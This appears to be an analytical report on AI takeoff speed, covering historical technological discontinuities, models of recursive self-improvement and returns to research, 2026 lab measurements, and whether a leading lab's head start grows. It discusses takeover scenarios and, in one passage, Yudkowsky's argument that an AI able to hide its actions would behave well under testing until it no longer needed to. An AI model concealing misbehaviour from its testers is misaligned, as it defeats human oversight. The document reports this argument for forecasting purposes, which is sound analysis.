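If capability climbs gradually, being first gives the leader less of an advantage. Rivals can defend themselves with their own AI, and they soon reach the leader's present level. Much of the profit has already gone to whoever sold the earlier versions. The leader also has less freedom to be careful, because a group that restricts its own AI for safety can't do anything decisive while others run theirs at full strength. So a writer who tells governments that the first to build self-improving AI will have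 all the time it needs to make AI safe is assuming that capability will jump.

Christiano doesn't think gradual progress protects everyone. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argues that a single project could gain a decisive lead even then, and Christiano accepted part of this in discussion. He agreed that a major world power might pull ahead of the others technologically and eventually be able to win a war easily, and that this would tend to take less time as progress sped up.

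He doubted that a company could do it. To have more computing power than everyone else combined, a project would need to account for a large fraction of the world's spending, and by then it would be more like a coalition of states. His concession means that a country the size of the United States or China could still do it. But the country would do it by outgrowing its rivals, who could see that happening, and being the first laboratory to cross a threshold would not by itself be enough.

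Both views could be partly right. Progress might be gradual until AI is somewhat below human level in general intelligence, then speed up sharply once it crosses a threshold. Issawiki suggests that this may resolve much of the disagreement, since Christiano mostly describes the world before the threshold and Yudkowsky the events after it. The engineer Eric Drexler, whom Issawiki quotes, thinks any fast takeoff would probably begin when a slow one was already well advanced. The leader's jump would then have to be big enough to beat rivals with strong AI of their own, which is much harder than beating a world without AI.

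Yudkowsky, the best-known defender of the jump, doesn't expect any country to benefit from it. He expects the economy to grow at about 5% a year until the day an AI that nobody controls kills everyone, including the people who built it.

### Jumps in older technologies

Both sides lean on historical examples, so it helps to know how often technologies jump. The research group AI Impacts studied this in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, still being updated in 2020). The researchers collected cases that people thought might be jumps, chose something measurable in each, and extended the past trend. They then counted how many years early each new record arrived. For example, if a measure had been rising by 2 units a year, stood at 600, and reached 800 five years later, it had made 100 years of progress in 5, so they would record a jump of 95 years.

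The researchers checked 38 trends and found that 20 had at least one jump of ten years' worth of progress or more. They counted 88 such jumps but judged that only 20 stood out clearly from the past trend. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, lists ten events that clearly put some trend more than a century ahead. She suggests causes only tentatively, and for a few of the ten she has little idea what the cause was.

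| Event | What jumped | What may have made the jump so large |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | It began a century-long burst of pyramid building |
| The steamship *Great Eastern* | Size of ships | One famous engineer thought it would be good |
| First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | A cable replaced ships |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | The first cable had failed after about a month |
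| First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of crossing | Planes had to fly about 1,600 miles before their speed counted |
| George Washington Bridge | Length of a bridge span | A new theory of bridge design, and a very busy crossing |
| Nuclear weapons | Explosive power by weight | A new source of energy, a threshold and huge spending |
| Paris Gun | Altitude | Germany wanted to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away |
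| Intercontinental missile | Speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic | An unpowered missile must be very fast to get that far |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7 | Temperature of superconduction | A surprising new family of materials |

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one jump of this size and clarity. That figure overstates how common jumps are, because the researchers picked trends that looked likely to contain them. *A prior for technological discontinuities* looked at 50 technologies separately and estimated that about 4 of them would show a jump that AI Impacts would call large and robust, and said even that might be too many. So large jumps do happen, but a forecaster needs a specific reason to expect one in a given technology.

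Nuclear weapons are the best precedent for people who expect a jump. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT, pound for pound, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Yet by Bostrom's dates, the follower caught up within a few years. On long-range missiles, another of the ten jumps, the follower caught up within months.

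The *Great Eastern* kept its lead for longer. By many measures, nobody built a bigger ship for about forty years, apparently because there was so little demand for one. Its owners never filled its holds, ran it at a loss for years and sold it to a company that used it to lay cable.

The *Great Eastern* also shows that the size of a jump depends on the trend it is measured against. The ship was about 400 years early compared with steady exponential growth in ship size. But the growth of British warships had been accelerating, and compared with that trend the ship was only 11 or 13 years early. Anyone who judges a new AI model by the old trend could similarly mistake it for a jump when progress had already been speeding up for a year.

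A jump often brings a new rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends changed speed sharply, and in fourteen of those at least one change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. Grace warns that she noticed this pattern quickly and hasn't checked it carefully. If it holds for AI, a leader who jumped would also progress faster afterwards, and a follower would have to repeat the discovery to reach the same speed.

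### What AI has done so far

The AI trends in the survey were smooth. The rating of the best chess program rose so evenly between 1984 and 2018 that a point in 2008, four years ahead of the trend, stands out on the graph. AlexNet, the 2012 program that made neural networks the standard way to recognize images, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend. These are only two cases, though, and both involve narrow skills.

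Coding is a better test, because Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about it in advance. In 2021 OpenAI had just released Codex, an AI that writes computer code. Yudkowsky thought it had "suddenly popped into existence" at a surprisingly high level, and he expected more jumps, along with some imitators. Christiano thought it was still useless and expected a series of slightly better assistants that would eventually speed up coding a great deal. Five years later, AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, after years in which assistants were useful for part of the job. Christiano's description fits better, although Yudkowsky was right to expect imitators, which make a lead harder to keep.

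The most direct evidence on general ability comes from Google DeepMind. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reported that the company had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, as one would expect at the stage Christiano called mediocre.

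One model, Gemini 4 Argon, did score above the trend. DeepMind credited that to more computing power and more organizational investment, and a rival with enough money can buy both. Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, was more enthusiastic in an interview published on November 29, where he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Both accounts can be true if help from AI only began to matter in the last few months, or if it contributes to the trend but hasn't changed it much yet.

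The steady index counts against the idea that a leading laboratory has already jumped. It can't rule out a jump next year, since the neutron count in a nuclear pile also looks unremarkable until the pile goes critical. METR's calculations in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) show signs of acceleration elsewhere, but faster improvement is still a climb.

Christiano's economic test hasn't come out either way. World output is growing nowhere near 19% a year, so neither the four-year doubling nor the one-year doubling has started. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay ordinary because regulation and habit delay new technology far longer than invention does. He noted that people could already design a vaccine in a day, and that the rest of the wait was bureaucratic. That is a fair objection to using the economy as the gauge. A laboratory could have a very powerful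 AI in house with almost no effect on growth, so a rival trying to judge its position would have to compare the AI systems themselves.

### A smooth average can hide a jump

Comparing AI systems by a general index can hide a jump in a single skill. Suppose the index is the average of scores on twenty skills, each out of 100, and one skill goes from 0 to 100 while the others stay the same. The index rises by 5 points. If it normally rises that much between models, nobody looking at it would notice anything unusual, even if the skill was breaking into other people's computers.

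A skill can jump even when the abilities underlying it improve smoothly. Suppose a job has 100 steps and a single mistake ruins the result. An AI that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes the job less than 1% of the time. At 99% per step it succeeds about 37% of the time, and at 99.9% about 90%. Its reliability per step has risen by less than five percentage points, but it has gone from almost always failing the job to usually finishing it. A leader at 99.9% can therefore do jobs that a follower at 99% usually fails, even though both are very good at each step.

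Grace found the same thing in older technologies. Planes got faster year after year, but they couldn't set a transatlantic record until one could carry enough fuel to cross the ocean. By 1919 planes could do it, and at the first attempt they beat the fastest ocean liners by a factor of about four. That jump would have astonished someone who had followed only the transatlantic record, but someone who had followed the range and speed of planes would have expected it.

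Grace expects jumpy narrow trends to average out into a smooth broad one, but she isn't sure, because a narrow trend can also start below the broad one and overtake it. Rockets overtook planes this way. Rocket speeds were rising faster than plane speeds, and any missile that could coast across the Atlantic had to travel at about 7,000 knots, hundreds of years ahead of the trend for planes. Grace thinks people who watched both trends in the 1950s could plausibly have predicted the jump.

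The same habit would help anyone judging AI forecasts. The skills worth plotting separately are those that could let a leader act against its rivals, such as breaking into computers, designing weapons and doing AI research without people. Concealment belongs on the list too, but it is the hardest to plot. Yudkowsky argues that an AI that could hide most but not all of its actions would wait before misbehaving, so its testers might see good behavior until it no longer had a reason to behave.

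## Estimate how strongly AI research would speed itself up

A steady climb like the one in DeepMind's index could still turn into an explosion if each improvement in AI made the next one come sooner. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that older technologies had feedback loops too, since better computer chips run better chip-design tools. Chips improved quickly for decades, but the loop didn't make them improve faster and faster. An explosion depends on whether AI adds research effort faster than improvements get harder to find.

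### A model with one number in it

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) describes a hypothetical laboratory where AI does all the research and the number of chips is fixed. It starts with one AI researcher writing one paper a month. After two papers, the laboratory can run the same AI on half the computing power, so its chips now hold two researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. Two researchers need three months to write six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months to write 18. The workforce keeps doubling, but each doubling takes longer than the last, and progress fizzles out.

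If each doubling instead takes only one and a half times as many papers as the one before, the first takes two months, the second a month and a half, and the third a little over a month. In theory, infinitely many doublings fit into eight months. The turning point between the two cases is where the number of papers needed exactly doubles each time.

Eth and Davidson capture this with a number called *r*, the returns to research. It is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort ever spent on it doubles once. "Software" here means how much research work a fixed set of chips can produce, so a smarter AI and a cheaper one both count. If *S* is software and *E* is total effort, and both start at 1, then

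$$S = E^{\,r}$$

To double *S*, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the last. But when AI does all the research on a fixed set of chips, doubling the software also doubles the effort available each month. So

$$\frac{\text{time for the next doubling}}{\text{time for the last doubling}} = \frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{1/r-1}$$

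Progress accelerates only if this ratio is below 1, which requires *r* to be greater than 1. In the imaginary laboratory, *r* is about 0.6 if the number of papers triples and 1.7 if it grows by half. In Bostrom's growth formula, *r* is effectively infinite because each doubling takes no more effort than the last.

Small differences in *r* matter a lot, but only after a while. Eth and Davidson estimate that software efficiency has recently doubled about every six months, so the table starts with that doubling time.

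| | *r* = 0.8 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling, compared with the last | 1.19 times as long | the same | 0.89 times as long |
| Second doubling | 7.1 months | 6 months | 5.3 months |
| Fifth doubling | 12 months | 6 months | 3.8 months |
| Improvement after one year | 3.6-fold | 4-fold | 4.4-fold |
| Improvement after three years | 21-fold | 64-fold | about 590-fold |
| Time for ten doublings | about 12 years | 5 years | a little over 3 years |

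At *r* = 1.2 the formula reaches infinity after 55 months, though physical limits would end the acceleration before then. At *r* = 0.8 progress never stops, but it keeps slowing down. After a year the two cases stand at 4.4 and 3.6, a difference smaller than the error in most measurements of AI progress, so an outside observer could be unable to tell them apart during that year.

A very fast year wouldn't prove that *r* is above 1, because the starting speed is separate from *r*. Eth and Davidson expect full automation of AI research to bring a one-time burst, because the chips that train a leading model can then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. They guess that software might double every month at first. Even with an *r* of 0.7, where each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, software would then improve roughly 30-fold in a bit under a year.

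The model also treats ten researchers working for one month as equal to one researcher working for ten months, but people duplicate each other's work and wait for each other's results. Allowing for that brings every case closer to the steady growth of *r* = 1, so explosions build and fizzles fade more slowly.

### What past research says about r

Researchers can estimate *r* before AI automates anything, because its definition doesn't depend on who supplies the effort. They divide the growth rate of software by the growth rate of human research effort. Eth and Davidson collect estimates for several fields, most of them by the research group Epoch AI.

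| Field | Estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Learning by trial and error (data needed) | 1.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Logic-puzzle solvers (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

They give image recognition the most weight because it uses the same kind of neural networks as today's models, and Epoch's preliminary work suggested that *r* for language models is at least as high. The last row is the roughest estimate, since it divides a 28% yearly improvement in the typical algorithm by about 7% yearly growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees.

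These figures leave out two sources of progress. Methods applied after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and giving the model tools, might raise *r* by up to a factor of two. Gaining new abilities, rather than getting old ones with less compute, might double it again. Eth and Davidson therefore put *r* at roughly 1 to 4. But all the data come from a period when researchers had more chips every year. To allow for a fixed number of chips, Eth and Davidson cut the range to about 0.5 to 2. They put the chance of an explosion at 30% to 60% if people don't stop it.

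A range of 0.5 to 2 includes both self-improvement that soon fizzles out and self-improvement that accelerates explosively. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, get similarly inconclusive results from their own estimates for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models. Much of the probability lies above the threshold of 1, but the estimates are uncertain enough that the true value could be on either side. They also describe big problems with the data, because nobody has a good measure of research effort or of the progress it produces. For image recognition, Epoch measured research effort by counting authors of relevant papers, which gives equal weight to a student's first paper and a senior researcher's breakthrough, and misses whatever companies don't publish.

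*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* makes a simpler calculation for language models. Algorithms became about three times as efficient each year and research effort also tripled, which gives an *r* of 1. This result depends on which estimate of progress one picks. The paper also lists estimates of 3.5-fold and 10-fold a year that count every stage of training. With the same growth in effort, those give an *r* of 1.1 and 2.1.

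### Can AI workers replace experiments?

The main objection to a software explosion is that AI research needs chips as well as thinking, because researchers test ideas by training models. Epoch estimated that in 2024 about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development went to experiments and about 10% to final training runs. A million AI researchers sharing the same chips might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

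How much this matters depends on how easily extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Economists measure that with the elasticity of substitution, which is low when each input is useless without the other. Suppose research effort depends equally on AI labor and on compute for experiments, and compute stays fixed.

| Elasticity of substitution | Effort with 10 times the labor | Effort with 1,000 times the labor |
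|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (poor substitutes) | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| 2 (good substitutes) | 4.3 times | 266 times |

In the first row, AI labor can at most double the effort, so there is no explosion whatever the value of *r*. In the second row, an explosion is possible, but doubling the labor multiplies effort by only 2^a, where *a* is labor's weight, so *r* must exceed 1/*a*. With equal weights, *r* must exceed 2. An efficient company would spend on each input in proportion to its weight, and one estimate puts researchers' salaries at about a third of the cost of training a model. By that estimate, *r* would have to exceed 3.

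But this arithmetic assumes that an experiment always takes the same amount of compute, whereas better software reduces the amount needed. If researchers can still learn what they need from a model the size of GPT-3, then doubling software efficiency doubles the number of experiments that the same chips can run. Labor and experiments then grow together, and the bar drops back to 1. If useful experiments have to grow along with the best model, the bar stays high. Eth and Davidson admit that once the leading system is the size of a "GPT-12", researchers may learn little from tests on something like GPT-3 and may need to train something like a GPT-10.

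That is probably the most important open question about *r*, and the existing data don't settle it. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from changes in the relative prices of researchers and compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which both helped write, calls the findings inconclusive, partly because it is unclear whether the need for experiments rises with the size of training runs.

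Some evidence favors the skeptics. Hans Gundlach and co-authors found that algorithms for the main training stage improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales but only about 1.5-fold at small ones. So a good part of what looks like software progress may depend on bigger computers. If research with a fixed number of chips went at the small-scale pace, *r* would fall by more than half, to about 0.6 in the estimate for image recognition. However, researchers may have found methods that suit large computers because they expected to have them. A laboratory with a fixed number of chips would look for other methods, and nobody knows how many there are to find.

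Eth and Davidson reply that AI researchers could get much more out of each experiment by catching bugs before a run starts, stopping it as soon as the answer is clear, and comparing its result with every earlier one. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute, so small tests can sometimes replace large ones. Research could also shift toward prompts, tools and fine-tuning, which need fewer chips. These are good reasons to expect that more labor could make up for some lack of compute. Without a test, it is much harder to believe that it could do so enough for a thousandfold increase in labor.

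Data may be another bottleneck. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on each combination of model design and public dataset from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The models were tiny by current standards and the test questions were fairly easy, but if the result holds for the big laboratories, an AI that is brilliant at designing networks would be working on the smaller part of the problem. An AI that can also produce or select good training data wouldn't have this limitation, which is why Eth and Davidson count data as part of software.

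### How long could it last?

The philosopher David Thorstad argued in 2024 that people who predict an intelligence explosion assume a long period of accelerating growth without enough evidence. Ideas get harder to find, a single slow step can hold up all the others, and physical resources run out. Genewein and colleagues cite Thorstad when they call sustained hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising, "a strong assumption". They add that friction usually slows growth long before it reaches infinity, producing an S-shaped curve.

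Under the model, this critique is stronger than it may seem. At *r* = 1.2, the doubling time takes six doublings to fall from six months to three. So *r* has to stay above 1 while software improves 64-fold for progress to become just twice as fast. An estimate of *r* from past data doesn't measure its value after that much improvement. And *r* must eventually fall, because there is a limit to what a fixed set of chips can do.

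*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models this decline with a reproduction number, the term epidemiologists use for the number of people each patient infects. Here it reflects how much an improvement helps later research relative to how quickly further progress gets harder. When it is above 1, improvements build on each other. As research nears the limits of a given approach, progress gets harder without bound, so the number falls below 1 and the acceleration ends. A major new idea could move the limits outward and restart the acceleration.

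The speedup could also reach a limit if AI improves only part of the process. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls the result a growth spurt. Suppose training has two steps that use equal amounts of compute, and AI makes one so efficient that it needs almost none. Training then takes about half as much compute as before, and that amount can't fall much further until AI improves the other step too.

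Eth and Davidson don't think the limits are close. By a rough estimate, a human brain performs 10^24 operations from birth to adulthood. The biggest AI training runs in 2025 used nearly 10^26. An AI that learned as efficiently as people do would therefore need about a hundred times less compute, which is between six and seven doublings of efficiency. Efficiency may be able to improve far beyond that, since nothing suggests that human brains are the best possible learners.

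Training also takes time, and an AI can't help with research until it is trained. If the first training run takes two months and each later run takes 10% less time than the last, an unlimited number of runs would fit into 20 months. If each takes 25% less time than the last, they would fit into eight. But a laboratory that uses efficiency gains to shorten its runs can't use the same gains to make better models. Davidson estimates that training would multiply the time between full automation and strongly superhuman AI by one to three. In Burtsev's model, adding research effort stops helping beyond some point. Within one development cycle, the benefit of an improvement can grow at most by the reproduction number, however many researchers a laboratory runs.

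The people who take an intelligence explosion most seriously mostly expect a limited one. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) guess that there is about a 60% chance that it would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. Three years of progress in one year would be alarming, but it is far less than the first builder would seem to need to become impossible to catch.

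### Adding chips and money back in

In reality companies would keep buying chips, and AI would help to design and make them. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the chance that each of three feedback loops could sustain acceleration on its own at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. The two chip loops are more likely to work but slower, because someone has to build factories. Acceleration over a decade is therefore more plausible than acceleration over a few months.

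Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model the economy as a whole. Research in one field makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two effects together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In their simulation, fitted to recent AI trends, software research becomes fully automatic and AI takes over just 5% of the work in other sectors. Growth in the model then becomes infinite within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't change this if automation spreads quickly enough.

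The simulation needs surprisingly little automation outside software. Six years is much longer than the weeks or hours Yudkowsky had in mind. The result can't be evidence for the values of *r* and the strength of the economic loop, because the simulation takes both as inputs.

Burtsev adds that laboratories can form a loop together even if none has one alone. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7, and each one's work adds another 0.4 through its benefit to the other. Neither would accelerate in isolation, but together they would, because their combined number is 1.1. An explosion would then happen across the whole field, and there might be no single "first to build self-improving AI".

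### What the 2026 measurements can tell us

While people still do part of the research, doubling the software doesn't double the research effort, so an *r* above 1 isn't enough to keep progress accelerating. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* turns the model into a test for this stage, based on three links: better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds research effort, and more effort produces better algorithms. Progress keeps accelerating on its own if the strengths of these links multiply to more than 1.

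The paper measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points. The paper sets the last link, *r*, at 1, so to pass the test, each extra point has to add about 15% to research effort, because 0.15 times 6.5 is roughly 1. For instance, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would pass if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

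The paper estimates what a point has been worth from the period since February 2025, when Anthropic released its first coding agent. The company's best public model gained 16 points over that period. AI hardly helped engineers at the start, but by April 2026 those in an Anthropic survey estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. That is about 9% more productivity per point, so the loop has a little over half the strength it needs. The paper considers the fourfold figure "very likely" an overestimate, since people are bad at judging how much a tool helps them.

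This is the most useful estimate so far, but it is not robust. If *r* is 2.1, as the highest estimate of algorithmic progress implies, each point needs to add only about 7%, and Anthropic would already pass. In a separate survey by METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, the top of the range was a doubling of engineers' productivity. If engineers became only that much more productive, each point has added about 4%, and Anthropic fails even if *r* is 2.1. The 9% figure is also an average over a period in which AI kept becoming more useful. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute spent on running AI coders had grown 100-fold in six months.

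Measures of code output need even more caution. Anthropic's contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. In a July note summarized in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions this makes individual researchers more than twice as productive. But according to another note there, software maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written fixes that pass the usual automatic tests. Merging more code also isn't the same as getting more research done. These figures would support an explosion only if they showed that new methods arrive sooner with the same compute and staff, and that the gain per point keeps growing.

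#### Anthropic's trend

METR has also plotted the capabilities of Anthropic's models over time, including unreleased ones, and the line bends upward. dprkay (2026) complains in *dprkay's Shortform* that METR could share almost none of the underlying data, and redraws the graph with different trend lines. One of them, which fits quite well, jumps when the larger Mythos models arrived and then rises 1.63 times as steeply as before. So it matters whether Mythos was a one-time gain from building a bigger model or the start of faster progress.

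In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist asks METR a more awkward question, which is why we shouldn't conclude that Anthropic simply scaled up the same training method as OpenAI a year later. OpenAI's progress on the Epoch index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced models that reason at length before answering. Nobody credited AI coders with that, because they weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's progress also sped up once, by about the same factor, in late 2025.

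That explanation fits the industry-wide results in Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, which found that progress sped up on three of four measures when reasoning models arrived. The exception was a coding test that allows few attempts and no outside tools, a setting that recent training hasn't focused on.

The shape of the graph is a fairly simple way to tell these stories apart. The index rises by about the same number of points whenever software doubles, so doubling at a steady rate produces a straight line. A new training method makes the line steeper once, after which it is straight again. A self-sustaining explosion makes it keep getting steeper. Anthropic's graph so far shows a bend, but it would support an explosion only if it kept getting steeper without a new method or a surge of chips to explain it.

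#### Google DeepMind's steady index

DeepMind's October finding of no significant speed-up points the other way. DeepMind had full access to its own data and strong commercial reasons to announce an acceleration. The finding fits a feedback loop too weak to sustain itself, like the one described in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

But a steady line can't exclude a loop that has only just become strong enough, since the cases in the table at *r* = 0.8 and *r* = 1.2 look almost the same for a year. Burtsev makes the general point that fast progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of self-amplification. A laboratory can move fast because it's rich, and a loop that has just crossed the threshold can be too slow to notice. To support Kavukcuoglu's later remark that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in recent gains, we would need to know how much slower the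 same people, with the same chips, would have been without the AI. If DeepMind published that figure for several successive generations of models, and it kept rising, it would be much stronger evidence than either statement.

#### OpenAI's pretraining record

The most dramatic measurement concerns pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Its prediction error is called the loss, or "perplexity" on a different scale, and lower is better. Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's own record of this loss in November, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, accepting that it would show competitors where the company stood. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same unseen sample of OpenAI's code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) plotted it for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* and fitted two straight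 lines that meet in February 2026. The loss fell by 0.022 a year before that date and by 0.156 a year afterward, about seven times as fast.

A sevenfold change is large, and easier tests or leaked answers are unlikely to explain it because one company tested every model on the same hidden text. But the second line covers less than a year and only a few models. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers an ordinary explanation. OpenAI had trouble scaling up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that arrived around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied everything people had learned in the meantime, and used chips it had stockpiled. The steep part of the line would then reflect a backlog of earlier progress, which gw considers the default explanation.

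Loss is also an incomplete measure of capability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) shares Anthropic's loss curve and notes that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on capability. A laboratory could therefore make great progress with a flat loss curve, and the reverse may also be possible. Broader capability measures don't show the break that appears in the loss, according to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026). METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they turn longer answers into better results.

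The loss record would support an explosion only if the line kept steepening after the backlog ran out, the gain made models more capable, and OpenAI showed that its AI found the methods responsible. Pachocki expects AI to contribute to a burst of advances in training methods as early as 2027, which is after the break that METR measured.

#### What would settle it

AI laboratories could collect better evidence. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes giving research teams randomly different amounts of labor and experimental compute to measure directly whether one can replace the other. Because that is expensive, it also suggests running the experiment with AI labor instead of human labor. The cheapest option is a survey asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling the researchers alone gave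 nearly as much progress as doubling both, the compute objection would be much weaker.

Companies could also publish how they split their research budgets between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Outsiders have almost no data on the last category, which would grow fastest in an intelligence explosion. Until companies publish it, an official who hears that a laboratory has begun such an explosion can ask how much faster research goes with the newest model than with the previous one, whether that speedup is still rising, and how much the laboratory's compute grew between the two models.

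## Work out whether a head start grows, holds or shrinks

Accelerating self-improvement doesn't by itself determine whether a head start grows. Even if each new model speeds up the leading laboratory's research by more than the last one did, the nearest rival might stay the same number of months behind, because it will be just as fast once it reaches the same level.

### On a shared path the time lead stays the same

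In the simplest case, the speed of progress depends only on how capable a laboratory's own AI already is. Ord writes this as

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = f(A)$$

where *A* is capability and *f* can be any function that stays above zero. A small gain *dA* then takes *dA*/*f(A)* of time, and adding up the small gains gives the time needed to climb from one level to another:

$$\text{time from } A_0 \text{ to } A_1 = \int_{A_0}^{A_1} \frac{dA}{f(A)}$$

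The integral does not depend on the date or the rival's position, so two laboratories with the same *f* take equally long to get from one level to another. If the follower reaches the leader's current level six months late, it reaches every later level six months late, whether the whole explosion takes ten years or ten days.

The capability lead, by contrast, depends on the shape of the leader's growth curve. The follower has the capability the leader had six months ago, so the ratio between them is the factor by which the leader has improved since then.

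If growth slows down, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's shrinks toward 1. For example, when *r* (the returns to research) is 0.8, each doubling takes 1.19 times as long as the one before. If the leader's first doubling takes six months, then at the end of it the leader is twice as capable as a follower six months behind. The ratio falls to 1.45 after three years and 1.18 after ten. Over the same period, the difference between them grows from 1 to about 78 times the leader's starting capability. The same lead can therefore be reported as growing or shrinking, depending on whether it is measured as a difference or a ratio.

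If the leader and the follower grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratio of their abilities stays constant. If ability doubles every six months, a leader with a six-month head start is always twice as able as the follower.

If growth is explosive, the ratio widens. A standard example is *A* = 1/(1 − *t*), which goes to infinity at *t* = 1. Measure *t* in years and put the follower 0.1 years, or about five weeks, behind. Then

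$$\text{capability lead} = \frac{1.1 - t}{1 - t} = 1 + \frac{0.1}{1 - t}$$

Real capability can't become infinite, so the table below supposes that progress stops at 1,000.

| Time (years) | Leader | Follower | Capability lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 9 | 11 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 10 | 101 |
| 1.09 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 1.099 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |

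The follower reaches each level of ability five weeks after the leader. For most of the year the leader is barely ahead, but in the last few days it becomes a hundred times as able as the follower. Five weeks later the two are equal.

The idea that the leader can never be caught may come from the vertical line at *t* = 1, where the leader seems to reach infinite capability while the follower's is still finite. Physical limits are one reason to doubt that line, and Ord gives another. Each round of self-improvement takes time, because the AI has to design, train and test its successor. Capability can reach infinity by a given date only if infinitely many rounds happen before then, so the time per round would have to shrink toward zero. Ord thinks this is highly unlikely.

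Growth can be very fast even when every round of improvement takes the same time. Suppose each round takes a month and turns capability *A* into *A* + *A*². Starting at 1, the leader goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. After the fifth round it is 1,807 times as capable as a follower one month behind, but the follower also reaches 3,263,442 a month later.

A head start in size can amount to a long head start in time. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) imagines countries that don't trade and whose economies grow faster the bigger they are. The American economy is about eight times the size of the British one, and under exponential growth it would stay eight times the size. On Forethought's explosive curve, the British economy has grown by only a seventh when the American one goes vertical. Britain follows the same curve, but reaches that point after a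 further wait seven times as long as the entire American explosion. Two AI laboratories a few months apart are much closer together than these two economies.

### Kokotajlo's argument for a decisive lead without a jump

A short lead that stays the same length in time can still be dangerous if it gives a bigger advantage as progress speeds up. Kokotajlo made this argument in 2019, starting from Christiano's expectation that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, with many projects improving gradually and copying each other. Even in that scenario, he argued, there was at least a 30% chance that a single AI project would become able to take over the world.

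A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90% of the time. Kokotajlo's first step was to apply this kind of rating to the history of war. He claimed that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country would have been at least 400 points above the whole world of 30 years earlier. For example, iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he thought the Germany of 1939 could have beaten the entire world of 1910. So a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered them, but none got that far ahead because several great powers always kept pace with one another.

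If progress goes 10 to 100 times faster, 30 years of progress would take 0.3 to 3 years. Kokotajlo concluded that a lead of that length would probably be decisive, and such leads are fairly common in technology.

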